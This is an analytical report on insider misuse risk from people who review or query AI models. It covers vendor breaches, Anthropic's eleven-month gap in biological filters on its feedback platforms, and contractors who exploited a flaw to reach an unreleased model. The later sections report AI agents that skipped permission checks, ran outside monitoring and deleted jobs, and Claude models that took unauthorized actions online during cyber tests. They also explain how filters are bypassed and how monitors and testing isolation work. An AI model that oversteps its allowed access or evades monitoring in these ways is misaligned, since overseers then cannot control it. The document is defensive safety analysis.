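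Williams's case is closer to the risk in AI review than Ivins's, because Williams needed only files and a buyer. However, a reviewer would rarely come across anything as finished as Trenchant's products, and a buyer for a biological method would probably be harder to find than a buyer for an exploit. Looking for only one type of insider would also be a mistake. Ivins had a long record of trouble that nobody followed up. Williams had an intelligence background, and his employer promoted him while he was stealing from it.

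The most recent case at an AI company remains unproven. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room, which officials described as an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty to the single charge of intercepting oral communications (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026). The judge who ordered his release on bond said there was "no spy story" for now (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026).

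### Headcount and the chance of misuse

Individual cases show how misuse happens but not how often to expect it. A simple model shows how the risk grows with the number of people who have access. Let p be the chance that one person misuses access during a year, and let N be the number of people who receive access in that year. Each person has a chance of 1 − p of behaving properly. If people act independently, the chance that all of them behave properly is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one person misuses access is therefore:

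P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Nobody has measured p for AI reviewers. The middle column below uses an assumed value of 1 in 10,000, and the others use values ten times lower and higher.

| People granted access in a year | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.02% | 0.22% | 2.2% |
| 1,500 | 1.5% | 14% | 78% |
| 50,000 | 39% | Over 99% | Nearly 100% |

Under the middle assumption, about one person in 10,000 would misuse their access. Misuse is then very unlikely in a team of 22 specialists, quite possible in a workforce of 1,500 and almost certain among 50,000 people, where about five would misuse their access. A company can therefore be right to trust each person and still expect misuse in a large group.

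The largest group has a real counterpart. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms during eleven months in which the company's biological classifiers were not running there. Workers on these platforms are paid to talk to a model or rate it. They were not reviewing flagged content, and most of them probably never asked about biology, so the appropriate p for them may be quite different from a reviewer's.

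Turnover makes N larger than the number of jobs. If a company has 1,500 reviewers and replaces half of them during the year, 2,250 people have had access, and P rises from 14% to 20%. After five years at that rate, the total is 5,250. Counting every leaver in full may overstate the risk a little, because someone who leaves after a few months has less time to misuse the access, although copying a file takes only minutes.

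The model also assumes that p is the same for everyone. This fails when attackers apply for the job, because a person who joined to steal has a p close to 1. If there is a 1% chance that the team of 22 includes an infiltrator, the chance of misuse rises from 0.22% to about 1.2%, and most of it comes from the possible infiltrator. The chance of hiring one probably grows with the value of the material, so a small team with access to the most dangerous content may be less safe than its size suggests.

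Reviewers don't decide independently whether to misuse their access. A pay cut can anger a whole team at once, and one corrupt reviewer can recruit others. For the same average probability that a reviewer misuses access in a year, these links make a year with no misuse more likely, but they also make it more likely that several reviewers misuse their access in the same year.

Finally, the model counts incidents without weighting them by severity. A transcript sent to the wrong colleague and a labeled set of working methods sold to a terrorist group each count as one misuse. Suppose a specialist could do 100 times as much harm as a general moderator, and both have the same p. The 22 specialists would then account for more expected harm than the 1,500 moderators, since 22 × 100 is 2,200, and a company that looked only at headcount would focus on the wrong group.

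### The scarcity of known cases

Critics of strict controls can point out that few AI reviewers are known to have misused flagged content. Ivins worked with spores, Williams ran a company that made exploits, and prosecutors have not charged the OpenAI engineer with taking anything from a review queue. If misuse were common, some of it should be known by now.

This is a reasonable argument, and the same model can be used to estimate how much it proves. Suppose a company gives 50,000 people access for a year and nobody misuses it. If p were above about 6 in 100,000, the chance of such a clean record would be less than 5%, so the assumed value of 1 in 10,000 would look too high.

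But a company only knows about the misuse it detects. If it detects one case in ten, the same clean record is compatible with a p of up to about 6 in 10,000, six times the assumed value. The argument therefore depends on how good detection is, and there are several reasons to think it is poor.

Reviewers open dangerous transcripts as part of their job, so the access log looks the same whether or not they have bad intentions. Rex Booth, security chief of the identity-management company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from a mistake or a hijacked account. SailPoint sells products for this problem, but Booth's point holds for AI review. A reviewer can also memorize an answer, which leaves no record. Remote work makes supervision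 harder, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that CISA's updated guide to insider threats gives more attention to how remote work changes an organization's control over access.

Williams stole from Trenchant for about three years, even though the company's business depended on keeping its exploits secret, and Trenchant learned of the leak from the FBI. AI companies have missed problems that should be easier to notice than a dishonest reviewer, who will try to hide. Anthropic did not notice for eleven months that classifiers were missing from its feedback platforms, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out, although engineers can test for that kind of fault.

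Weak detection doesn't show that hidden misuse exists, and the possibility of undiscovered incidents doesn't justify unlimited security spending. The lack of known cases is better evidence against some kinds of misuse than others. An attack based on leaked instructions would probably become known, even if investigators never traced it to a reviewer. A quiet sale to a foreign government or a folder of transcripts on a former reviewer's home computer might never be discovered.

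## Outsourced reviewers and data workers

Misuse is even harder to detect when the reviewer works for another company. A developer that outsources review contracts with a main vendor, which hires the workers or passes part of the job to a subcontractor. The developer still decides which material leaves its systems, but the vendor or subcontractor chooses who reads it.

Futurism describes one such chain. Surge AI, a data-labeling company, recruits contractors to train models such as Anthropic's Claude through a subsidiary called DataAnnotation.Tech, so two companies stand between Anthropic and the person at the keyboard. Contracts differ, but the usual arrangements are roughly these:

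| | Developer's employee | Moderator at an outsourcing firm | Contractor on a labeling platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires | Developer | Vendor or subcontractor | Platform, often task by task |
| Who checks | Developer | Vendor, to a standard in the contract | Platform, mostly online |
| Whose computer | Developer's | Usually the vendor's, in its office | Usually the worker's own, at home |
| Who supervises | Developer | Vendor | Platform, mainly through quality scores |

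The review software can belong to another company. OpenAI (2026) lists its subprocessors, the outside firms that handle customers' data on its behalf. They include Cinder, which runs a content moderation platform in the United States, and TaskUs, an outsourcing firm that does content moderation from the Philippines. Three companies could therefore handle a flagged conversation before anyone decides whether it broke a rule.

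Liability for a leak is clearest when it involves customer data. In a contract for business customers, OpenAI (2024) required everyone working on its behalf, including outsiders, to keep customer data confidential. European data protection law also keeps a company liable to its customers when a subprocessor it hired fails to protect their data. Neither rule fits a leaked toxin recipe well. The victims would not be party to any of the contracts involved, and it is unclear which company, if any, would have to compensate them.

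Outsourced workers sometimes take legal action against their employer's client. Moderators who lost their jobs at Sama, an outsourcing firm with offices in Kenya, did so against Meta, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025).

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI states on a help page for ChatGPT users that its own staff and "trusted service providers" may access user content to investigate abuse. It promises to share no more than the purpose requires, but the page does not name the providers.

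OpenAI's subprocessor list names firms, but it mainly covers developers and business customers. As of July 2026, it listed TaskUs and the consulting firm Accenture for "moderation of content". OpenAI may send such firms samples of content its models have flagged, and the moderation platform keeps the samples only during the review. OpenAI excludes no category of content from this arrangement and does not mention biology.

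Anthropic's arrangements are less clear. StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026), an unofficial copy of the company's June list, includes several firms for user support, among them Nutun in South Africa and Boldr in Canada, but none for human content moderation. A month later, *Nutun as Trust and Safety Subprocessor*, from the tracking service ConductAtlas, listed Nutun under "Trust and Safety" but marked the entry as low confidence because the service had only a truncated document. Anthropic says that safety-related review may take place in countries where it or its affiliates operate, which is consistent with review by its own staff but does not rule out vendors.

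There appears to be no public evidence that outsourced staff at either company read flagged biological content. OpenAI's terms would allow it, though, and OpenAI has already hired contractors through a vendor to test whether they could extract harmful biological information from a model. A list of subprocessors would not necessarily include the firms that supply such workers, because testers and labelers may never handle customer data.

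### How vendors have lost control of sensitive material

Known failures at vendors involve other kinds of sensitive material, but they are still useful evidence because a vendor would probably protect a review queue of hazardous biology content with much the same offices, software and staff.

The problem with Sama's work for OpenAI arose when the work was commissioned. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes three contracts from late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT. In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot to collect images and delivered 1,400. According to a billing document, some were in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse.

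OpenAI said it had never wanted that category, blamed a miscommunication and said it had not opened the images. Sama said that OpenAI had added instructions about illegal categories after the work began, and that Sama's own staff had not vetted the request through the proper channels. Sama dismissed the staff responsible and canceled all its work for OpenAI eight months early. By both accounts, nobody with the authority to refuse the request checked it before workers started collecting images. A vendor asked to find difficult examples of dangerous biology could make the same mistake.

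Teleperformance, a much larger outsourcing firm, faced an allegation about access to files. In 2022 Forbes reported that outside moderators for TikTok could open a largely unsecured collection of child abuse images used as a reference guide, according to The Tribune's *TikTok showing child sexual abuse videos to content moderators*. ProPakistani, also summarizing Forbes, adds that the file was a spreadsheet called "Daily Required Reading", that hundreds of people had access to it, and that Teleperformance could open it outside the office. If this is right, the failure was in the file's permissions, which gave access to far more people than the task required.

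Teleperformance denied using such material. Its *External assessment in the US* (2022) reported that an internal audit had found no apparent abuse images in the company's training. A consulting firm then held ten focus groups with moderators and found nothing that contradicted the audit. However, these findings concerned documents that Teleperformance had provided, while the employees said the spreadsheet came from TikTok. Both accounts could be true, since a client's file can circulate at a vendor without being part of the vendor's own training.

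Moderators need real examples to apply a rule consistently, which is presumably why someone made the spreadsheet. The equivalent for biology would be a small file of dangerous answers, each labeled with the correct decision. That file would be more hazardous than most of the material in the review queue.

Guidelines have leaked more often than examples. In 2025 Business Insider found 85 Google Docs from the data-labeling company Scale AI that anyone with the link could read and, in some cases, edit. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, reports that the documents included at least seven confidential Google manuals about problems with its chatbot Bard, and 700 prompts from a project for xAI. Scale had left public sharing on and disabled it only after the report. Scale's spreadsheets also listed contractors' private email addresses next to labels such as "cheating",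 which would have helped anyone looking for a worker to bribe.

Surge AI made a similar mistake when it left a spreadsheet in an open Google Drive folder. The spreadsheet listed more than 120 websites that workers could use when training Claude and more than 50 that they had to avoid. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, Anthropic said it had not known about the list, which Surge had reportedly created independently. If so, Anthropic could not have set permissions on the file.

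The magazine Inc. separately uncovered safety guidelines that Surge had written for chatbot training. Under the guidelines, according to Futurism, a chatbot should refuse to explain how to break into an office building but may describe in general terms how burglars get past security. Surge said the document was several years old and purely for internal research, although it was last updated in July 2024. The burglary example shows where a refusal starts, which someone trying to get around a filter would want to know, but nothing reported from the Scale or Surge files would help anyone build a weapon.

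In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase revealed that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to share customer records, which could cost the company up to $400 million, according to Weiss and Roberts (2025). The breach affected more than 69,000 customers. In a later court filing, lawyers alleged that an employee at a TaskUs center in Indore, India, had begun stealing Social Security numbers and bank details in September 2024 and had agreed to sell them to the criminals (Fortune, 2025).

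In January 2025, TaskUs caught an employee using her own phone to photograph customer data on her work computer, according to TechNadu's *Customer Data Leak in India Could Be the Source of December 2024*. Support agents need to open customer records, so the access log would have looked normal, and it would not have recorded the photographs. A simple control, a properly enforced ban on phones near the screens, would have made the theft much harder. TaskUs then dismissed more than 200 people, which suggests either that many had taken part or that the company could not tell who had.

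TaskUs also reviews flagged content for OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) listed the firm as a moderator in April 2025, before Coinbase disclosed the breach, and still did so in July 2026. The OpenAI work takes place in the Philippines and the Coinbase thefts happened in India, so there is no reason to think the same people were involved. But in both jobs, workers can photograph the sensitive material they are allowed to open, which for OpenAI's reviewers can include dangerous answers.

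Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to train AI models, was breached through third-party software, which better supervision would not have prevented. In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code stole login details from companies that used the library. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). An extortion gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples, including two videos that appeared to show contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not confirm the gang's claims.

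Mercor was breached through malicious outside code that it had trusted, so background checks on its experts would not have helped. The breach put several rival developers at risk at once because they all used Mercor. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* (Bindley, 2026) reports that at least seven class-action lawsuits followed within weeks.

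The commercial damage seems to have been limited. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July, Mercor was in talks with investors at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation the previous October, and that its customers still included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those customers may have been satisfied with the repairs, or they may have had few other places to find so many experts.

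These cases suggest that developers struggle to see what happens at their vendors. Business Insider found the open files at Scale and Surge, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned of an incident involving a few contractors at its data-labeling vendors only through an outside tip in April 2026. The cases don't show how often vendors fail, since journalists rarely write about contracts that go well.

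### Why developers outsource anyway

A vendor can supply a team in weeks and disband it when the work ends. It can also supply reviewers who speak languages that a developer's own staff don't. Teleperformance's moderators in Tunis, for example, handle TikTok videos from the Middle East and North Africa.

Night cover is hard for a small team. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. A team of 22 specialists could keep about five people on duty at any time. If they also had to cover ten languages, most languages would have nobody on duty at night.

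OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, or $112.50 for a nine-hour shift. Workers told Perrigo that they had to label 150 to 250 passages per shift, while Sama put the number at 70, so each passage cost OpenAI between 45 cents and $1.61. A biologist with a doctorate would cost many times as much, and most flagged content doesn't require that expertise.

Some workers want these jobs. When Sama canceled the OpenAI contracts, employees objected that the work supported their families. Most of them moved to other projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 for working with explicit content, and some lost their jobs.

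The low price comes partly from low wages. Perrigo reported that Sama's workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Class action suit launched over Teleperformance working conditions* (2023) reports that some of Teleperformance's TikTok moderators in Colombia earned as little as $10 a day. Call center staff of the kind bribed for Coinbase's data typically earned $500 to $700 a month, according to teiss' *Bribery scheme at Indian call center*. If the breach cost Coinbase the full $400 million, that would be about $5,800 per affected customer, almost a year's pay for one of those agents. A criminal can offer such a worker several months' wages and still expect a large profit.

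Higher pay would make staff more expensive to bribe but would not make them incorruptible. Peter Williams stole from Trenchant even though it paid him very well.

High turnover increases the number of people who gain access. Content moderators usually stay no more than a year, according to an article collected in the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 450*. If a vendor with 1,500 seats replaced everyone once a year, 9,000 people would have read flagged content after five years, and most of them would no longer work for the vendor.

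Vendors also serve many clients from the same buildings. A worker whom criminals have recruited to steal bank details could later move to an AI developer's queue, or share a canteen with people who work on it. The developer may never learn that the vendor had doubts about that worker, because the vendor hires the staff and keeps their personnel files.

A developer can write its standards into the contract, but it then depends on the vendor to report honestly whether those standards are being met. After Perrigo's investigation, OpenAI said its "previous understanding" had been that Sama offered individual counseling and that specially trained workers would handle sensitive information. Two of the four workers Perrigo interviewed said they could attend only group sessions. Sama denied this. It would be just as hard for a developer to notice that a vendor had recorded background checks without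 doing them.

Poor working conditions are a security problem as well as a problem for the workers, because a worker who feels badly treated has more reason to accept a bribe and less reason to report a colleague who has. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found that directly employed moderators in Britain and the United States generally get better psychological support than those at vendors, and at one vendor in Turkey moderators had to use their designated breaks to see the psychologist.

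A well-run vendor can be safer than a careless developer that employs its reviewers directly. Moderators in a supervised office where phones are banned have fewer chances to copy a screen than employees who review cases at home. TaskUs caught its employee about four months after the alleged thefts began, partly because witnesses reported her, while Trenchant took about two years to learn of Williams's thefts.

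### Splitting the queue between vendors and employees

Many developers would probably prefer a compromise in which vendors review ordinary harms, such as harassment, fraud and sexual content, while employees review anything related to weapons. Vendors would handle most of the volume, and developers would vet and supervise the few people who read the most dangerous material.

*TikTok’s moderators still review child abuse despite vow to exit* (The Star, 2023) describes a similar attempt by TikTok and Teleperformance in Tunis. An AI system sorted videos into queues so that better-trained staff would review the worst ones, and some moderators worked in a room with restricted access. This was only a partial test of the idea because the people in that room still worked for the vendor.

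Teleperformance's experience shows how hard it is to define which content is too harmful to review. In November 2022 the company promised to give up the "highly egregious" part of its moderation business. Four months later it was still working out what that meant, and its staff in Tunisia were still reviewing child abuse material. It had to settle the question for about 40 clients, each with 30 or 40 contracts. It also said it was honoring existing contracts, which typically ran for two or three years.

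An AI developer only has to interpret its own rules, but some categories overlap. Most of the queries in the ChatGPT poison and bioweapon case concerned poisons. A question about poisoning a relative could fall under domestic violence, self-harm or chemical weapons, depending on the substance and the asker's purpose. The first reviewer often has to read the whole conversation, including the AI's answer, to tell which category applies.

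How often dangerous conversations reach the vendor depends on the software that sorts them. Suppose 1,000 of the conversations a company flags in a month contain dangerous biology, and the company sends all biology conversations to its own employees and the rest to the vendor. If its filter recognizes 96% of biology conversations, as OpenAI's topical classifier did in testing, about 40 of the dangerous ones would still go to the vendor.

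The company could instead send employees only the conversations that a second filter flags as dangerous, so they don't have to read harmless biology. OpenAI's reasoning monitor caught about 84% of dangerous items on deliberately hard examples, and it checks only what the first filter passes on. At those rates, employees would get about 800 of the 1,000 dangerous conversations and the vendor would get about 200.

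| Rule for sending cases to employees | Dangerous cases employees get | Dangerous cases the vendor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Everything about biology | 960 | 40 |
| Only biology that a second filter judges dangerous | About 800 | About 200 |

Sorting by topic is clearly safer, but it gives employees far more harmless material to read. Under both rules, the vendor still receives the cases the software misses, which may include those from the most careful users. Actual results could be better than these numbers, because the second filter's test was unusually hard, or worse, because people who disguise a weapons project are trying to defeat this kind of sorting.

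Even 40 cases a month is a large improvement on 1,000. If they were spread across 1,500 moderators, most moderators would go years without opening one. A dishonest moderator would have to wait a long time and could not choose the topic. This is good protection against the leak of one random transcript, but a vendor would soon undo it by keeping copies of escalated cases in a shared folder.

The split also requires the developer to tell vendor staff how to recognize a weapons case so they can pass it on. Detailed guidelines are hazardous themselves, and a vendor might keep them in the same kind of shared document that Scale and Surge left open. A vague rule, such as passing on anything technical about toxins or infectious organisms, is safer to distribute.

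A vague rule also lets moderators stop reading sooner, because they only have to notice the subject, which takes a few lines. To decide whether an answer is really dangerous, they would have to read all of it. As a result, more harmless cases reach the developer's own queue, where its most expensive reviewers have to read them.

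## Reading dangerous outputs versus querying an unblocked model

A moderator who opens a flagged conversation reads the answer to someone else's question. Some contractors' work gives them unblocked model access, which lets them put their own questions to a model whose blocking classifiers are off. This kind of access is usually more dangerous, and tens of thousands of contractors at Anthropic had it for almost a year without the company noticing.

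### What follow-up questions add

A reader sees only what arrives in the queue. Suppose a harmful project has ten steps, and each transcript about it covers one step at random. The reader would need about 29 transcripts on average to see every step, because later transcripts would mostly repeat steps already seen. A real queue also mixes many projects. If only one transcript in 50 concerned this project, the average would rise to almost 1,500. Someone with unblocked access could ask about all ten steps in ten questions.

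They could also ask what an unfamiliar term means, describe their equipment, and return after a failed attempt to ask what went wrong. A transcript was written for another person, with different equipment and perhaps much more training. Help with failures could be especially valuable, since Jia and colleagues estimated that learning to diagnose unfamiliar ones takes years.

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices who could question unfiltered models did no better on the core tasks than those with only the internet, but those models date from mid-2025. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons.

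Reading dangerous outputs is sometimes riskier than querying an unblocked model. A reviewer may see a user's unpublished data, or an expert's verdict on which answers are correct, and nobody could get either by asking the model. Querying also tends to leave better evidence, because the questions show what a person wants to know, whereas a dishonest reviewer's access log looks like everyone else's. That evidence only helps a company that records the questions and has some way of finding the suspicious ones.

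### Why testers need it

Testers who question a model through its filters learn mostly about the filters. They have to question it without filters to find out what an attacker who got past them could learn from it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives this reason for letting outside cybersecurity testers use models with reduced safeguards. Engineers also need realistic dangerous answers to train and test the filters, and they can't collect many if the filters cut the model off whenever it starts to write one.

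Few people do the most sensitive tests. The LessWrong analysis estimates that fewer than ten experts may have worked on some of the evaluations behind Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed for novel weapons. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The analysis calls for more experts and for independent assessors. Adding them would make such judgments more reliable but could also give more people unblocked access.

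It also suggests a minimum that would avoid this problem. An outside assessor could read all the unpublished data behind the company's judgment and put follow-up questions to the company, without querying the model. But an assessor who only reads results depends on the company having asked the model the right questions.

Most people who are paid to talk to a model don't need an unblocked one. A biology filter barely affects a worker who rates answers about travel or tax returns, apart from the occasional false alarm. A developer could therefore leave the filters on for general work and turn them off only for particular testers on particular tasks.

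### Eleven months without biological filters

Anthropic disclosed in its August *Risk Report* (2026), the second of its regular assessments of catastrophic risk, that it began releasing models with biological blocking classifiers in May 2025 but left its human feedback platforms uncovered until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people used the platforms in that time and generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that the vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations, so they had full unblocked access. Most of them presumably never found out, because someone who asks about ordinary things can't tell that a filter isn't running.

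The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. The missing record probably explains why the problem lasted so long. If the flags had still been recorded, a reviewer would have had a good chance of noticing that dangerous answers were getting through.

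Anthropic left the vetting of these workers to its vendors. It wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its term for people who seek known, rather than novel, chemical or biological weapons. In a footnote, it added that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have gotten a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

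Anthropic staff vetted customers who wanted an exemption from the model's blocks. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) listed this vetting among its protections against known chemical and biological weapons. Thousands of contractors had the same exemption without that vetting.

### The search through old transcripts

After Anthropic found the gap, it used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk for harmful biological content.

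| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to rud.is, the reasoning is that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks.

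The search is good evidence against blatant misuse by many people. If Sonnet 5 caught 84% of dangerous conversations, the rate OpenAI's reasoning monitor achieved on hard examples, it would have missed both of two unrelated dangerous conversations less than 3% of the time. Anthropic could estimate the true rate by checking its records for how many of the red-teamers' known attempts to extract biological information Sonnet 5 flagged.

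A careful person would be harder to find. The 133 million exchanges average about 2,700 per worker, or roughly 240 a month, so the average worker used the models often even if each conversation was short. Someone could have spread a project over dozens of harmless-looking conversations. Sonnet 5 would have missed such a project if it assessed each conversation separately. Grouping the conversations by worker would give a better chance of finding one. According to rud.is, Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because its customers could also spread a project over many conversations.

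The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also doubts that an attacker needs weeks. A person or group might be stuck at only one or two points, and a single conversation could get them past one. This objection matters most for people who already have training. Anthropic's argument holds up better for a novice who lacks most of the necessary knowledge and skill, because they would still need a lot of help.

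The search was weakest on the red-teaming transcripts. Red-teamers ask for dangerous biology as part of their job, so an infiltrator among them could have explained every flagged question. Staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts. If an infiltrator had written five of them, the chance that staff read at least one was about 34%, and they would still have had to notice something wrong with a conversation that looked like assigned work. Anthropic had already named red-teaming as a job an attacker could have used to get in. A small team could have read all 378 in a few days, and comparing each conversation with the worker's assigned tasks would have revealed more than reading the text alone.

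A search of transcripts can't show what people did with the answers afterward. But finding no clearly concerning conversations lowers the probability of serious misuse more than a lack of known attacks would, because it is the result of a deliberate search.

### Why the risk rating changed anyway

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August it retroactively changed that rating to "low", explaining that the earlier assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

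Staff had found no clear misuse, so the main reason for the change was what the mistake implied about the company's other safeguards. Anthropic wrote that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is sensible, because a company that overlooks 50,000 people for eleven months has probably overlooked something else, and searching one platform's transcripts can't rule that out.

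The August report includes a smaller example of a convenient setting that removed both a safeguard and the means of noticing its absence. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and ran outside Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic discovered them only after one had deleted a large number of other jobs, as rud.is recounts. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

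It is hard to know how much worse "low" is than "very low" because, as Thezvi points out, the ratings have no strict definitions, and Anthropic did not attach a probability to either. With the new rating, Anthropic does at least acknowledge that the February one was too favorable.

Outsiders have not checked the search. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request an external review of the risk reports but had not done so for this one. Anthropic said it published such failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable, so nobody outside those companies knows whether their contractors had similar access.

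### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

The same report describes the incident at data-labeling vendors that Anthropic learned of from an outside tip in April 2026. It involved far fewer people than the missing filters did, but it was deliberate. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) had introduced that month as "our most capable frontier model to date". Anthropic was keeping it from general release because of its hacking abilities.

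The contractors' route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks they could reach Mythos Preview without biological blocking classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took the model's weights (the files needed to run a copy of it), reached customer data, or broke into the company's core networks.

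The 90 minutes show that Anthropic could act quickly once it knew, but they don't make up for the weeks before the tip, when the contractors could ask whatever they liked. Anthropic did keep logs and reviewed them afterward.

Thezvi accepts that the contractors probably weren't working on weapons and would worry most about distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. The copy might keep some of the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. A distiller would need many more answers than a weapons builder, which should make distillation easier to spot. According to Rud.is, Anthropic's threshold for a successful distillation attack is roughly 10,000 transcripts.

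On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg reported unauthorized access to Mythos Preview. The timing fits, but neither The Next Web nor rud.is connects that report with the contractors, and there may have been two separate incidents.

Neither group of contractors had to trick a model into answering. Anthropic had designed its 2025 safeguards largely around jailbreaks that work on most questions in a field, and it had paid outsiders to look for them. Thezvi concludes that when someone claims to have beaten a filter, there is a good chance they went around it. Testing how well classifiers resist clever prompts doesn't show a company which accounts they don't cover. To find those accounts, the company could send a harmless test message from every platform each day and investigate whenever the message fails to trigger the filter as it should.

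### Rules for outside testers

Anthropic published stricter rules for outside testing partners on August 31, 2026, but in response to a different problem. In July it had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without cyber safeguards, as intended, but a partner's misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

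Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It then asked every organization that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- **Isolation.** By default, tests run in a sealed computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model. The access keys stay outside it, and the partner checks the setup before each evaluation.
- **A trial escape.** Before the real test, the partner has the model look for weaknesses in the environment and then try to break out, under close supervision and without internet access.
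- **Solvable tasks.** The partner confirms that each challenge can be completed, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.
- **Explicit limits.** The prompt tells the model which targets and actions are allowed. Limits should be instructions, such as an order not to use the internet, since a claim that there is no internet may turn out to be false.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the limits of the exercise watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model oversteps, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

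Outside testing has resumed under these rules, which Anthropic also follows internally. Anthropic is preparing companion rules for partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards.

A later search suggests why partners' environments deserved the attention. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet, and that the same partner had built all four evaluations. This search had an easier target than the one for biological misuse, because a transcript can show an internet connection fairly clearly, while a red-teamer's reason for asking about a toxin may not appear anywhere.

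The published rules control what a model can do to the outside world. They do not require background checks on a partner's staff, or limit how many of them may query the model or how long the partner may keep dangerous answers. They also apply only to cyber testing, so they would not have covered the workers on the human feedback platforms.

The live monitoring could be adapted to people. A monitor given a red-teamer's assigned questions could alert someone when they began asking about a different organism or requesting help with a failed experiment. Good red-teamers improvise, so it would raise false alarms, and somebody would have to read those conversations. Even so, it would catch some misuse as it happened, whereas Anthropic's search began only after the contractors had worked without filters for eleven months.

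## Need-to-know access and showing reviewers less

Most of the contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms did not need unfiltered answers about biology but could get them. Governments have long prohibited such access under the need-to-know rule, which lets people see only the material a specific task requires, whatever their rank. An AI company can apply this rule by letting fewer people open a case and by showing less of the case to those who do.

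### Need to know, clearance and least privilege

*Need-to-know*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term as a decision by someone who holds official information that another person requires a specific part of it to carry out official duties. Because the decision concerns particular information, it has to be made again for the next case.

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information up to a given level, but it does not entitle the holder to see everything at that level. A US government booklet, available from The Black Vault, calls need to know the "third and final requirement" for access. Under the guidance in the US Marine Corps' *Need-to-Know*, people should request only what their work requires, and whoever holds the information must check that need before sharing it, even with someone who has the right clearance.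 The need ends with the assignment, so someone who has left a project has no claim to updates.

Least privilege concerns system permissions. NIST's *least privilege* entry describes it as restricting users, and the programs that act for them, to the minimum they need for their assigned tasks. It overlaps with need-to-know, and one definition in Fraunhofer's *Need To Know* treats the two as the same idea, with need-to-know usually applied to people and least privilege to processes.

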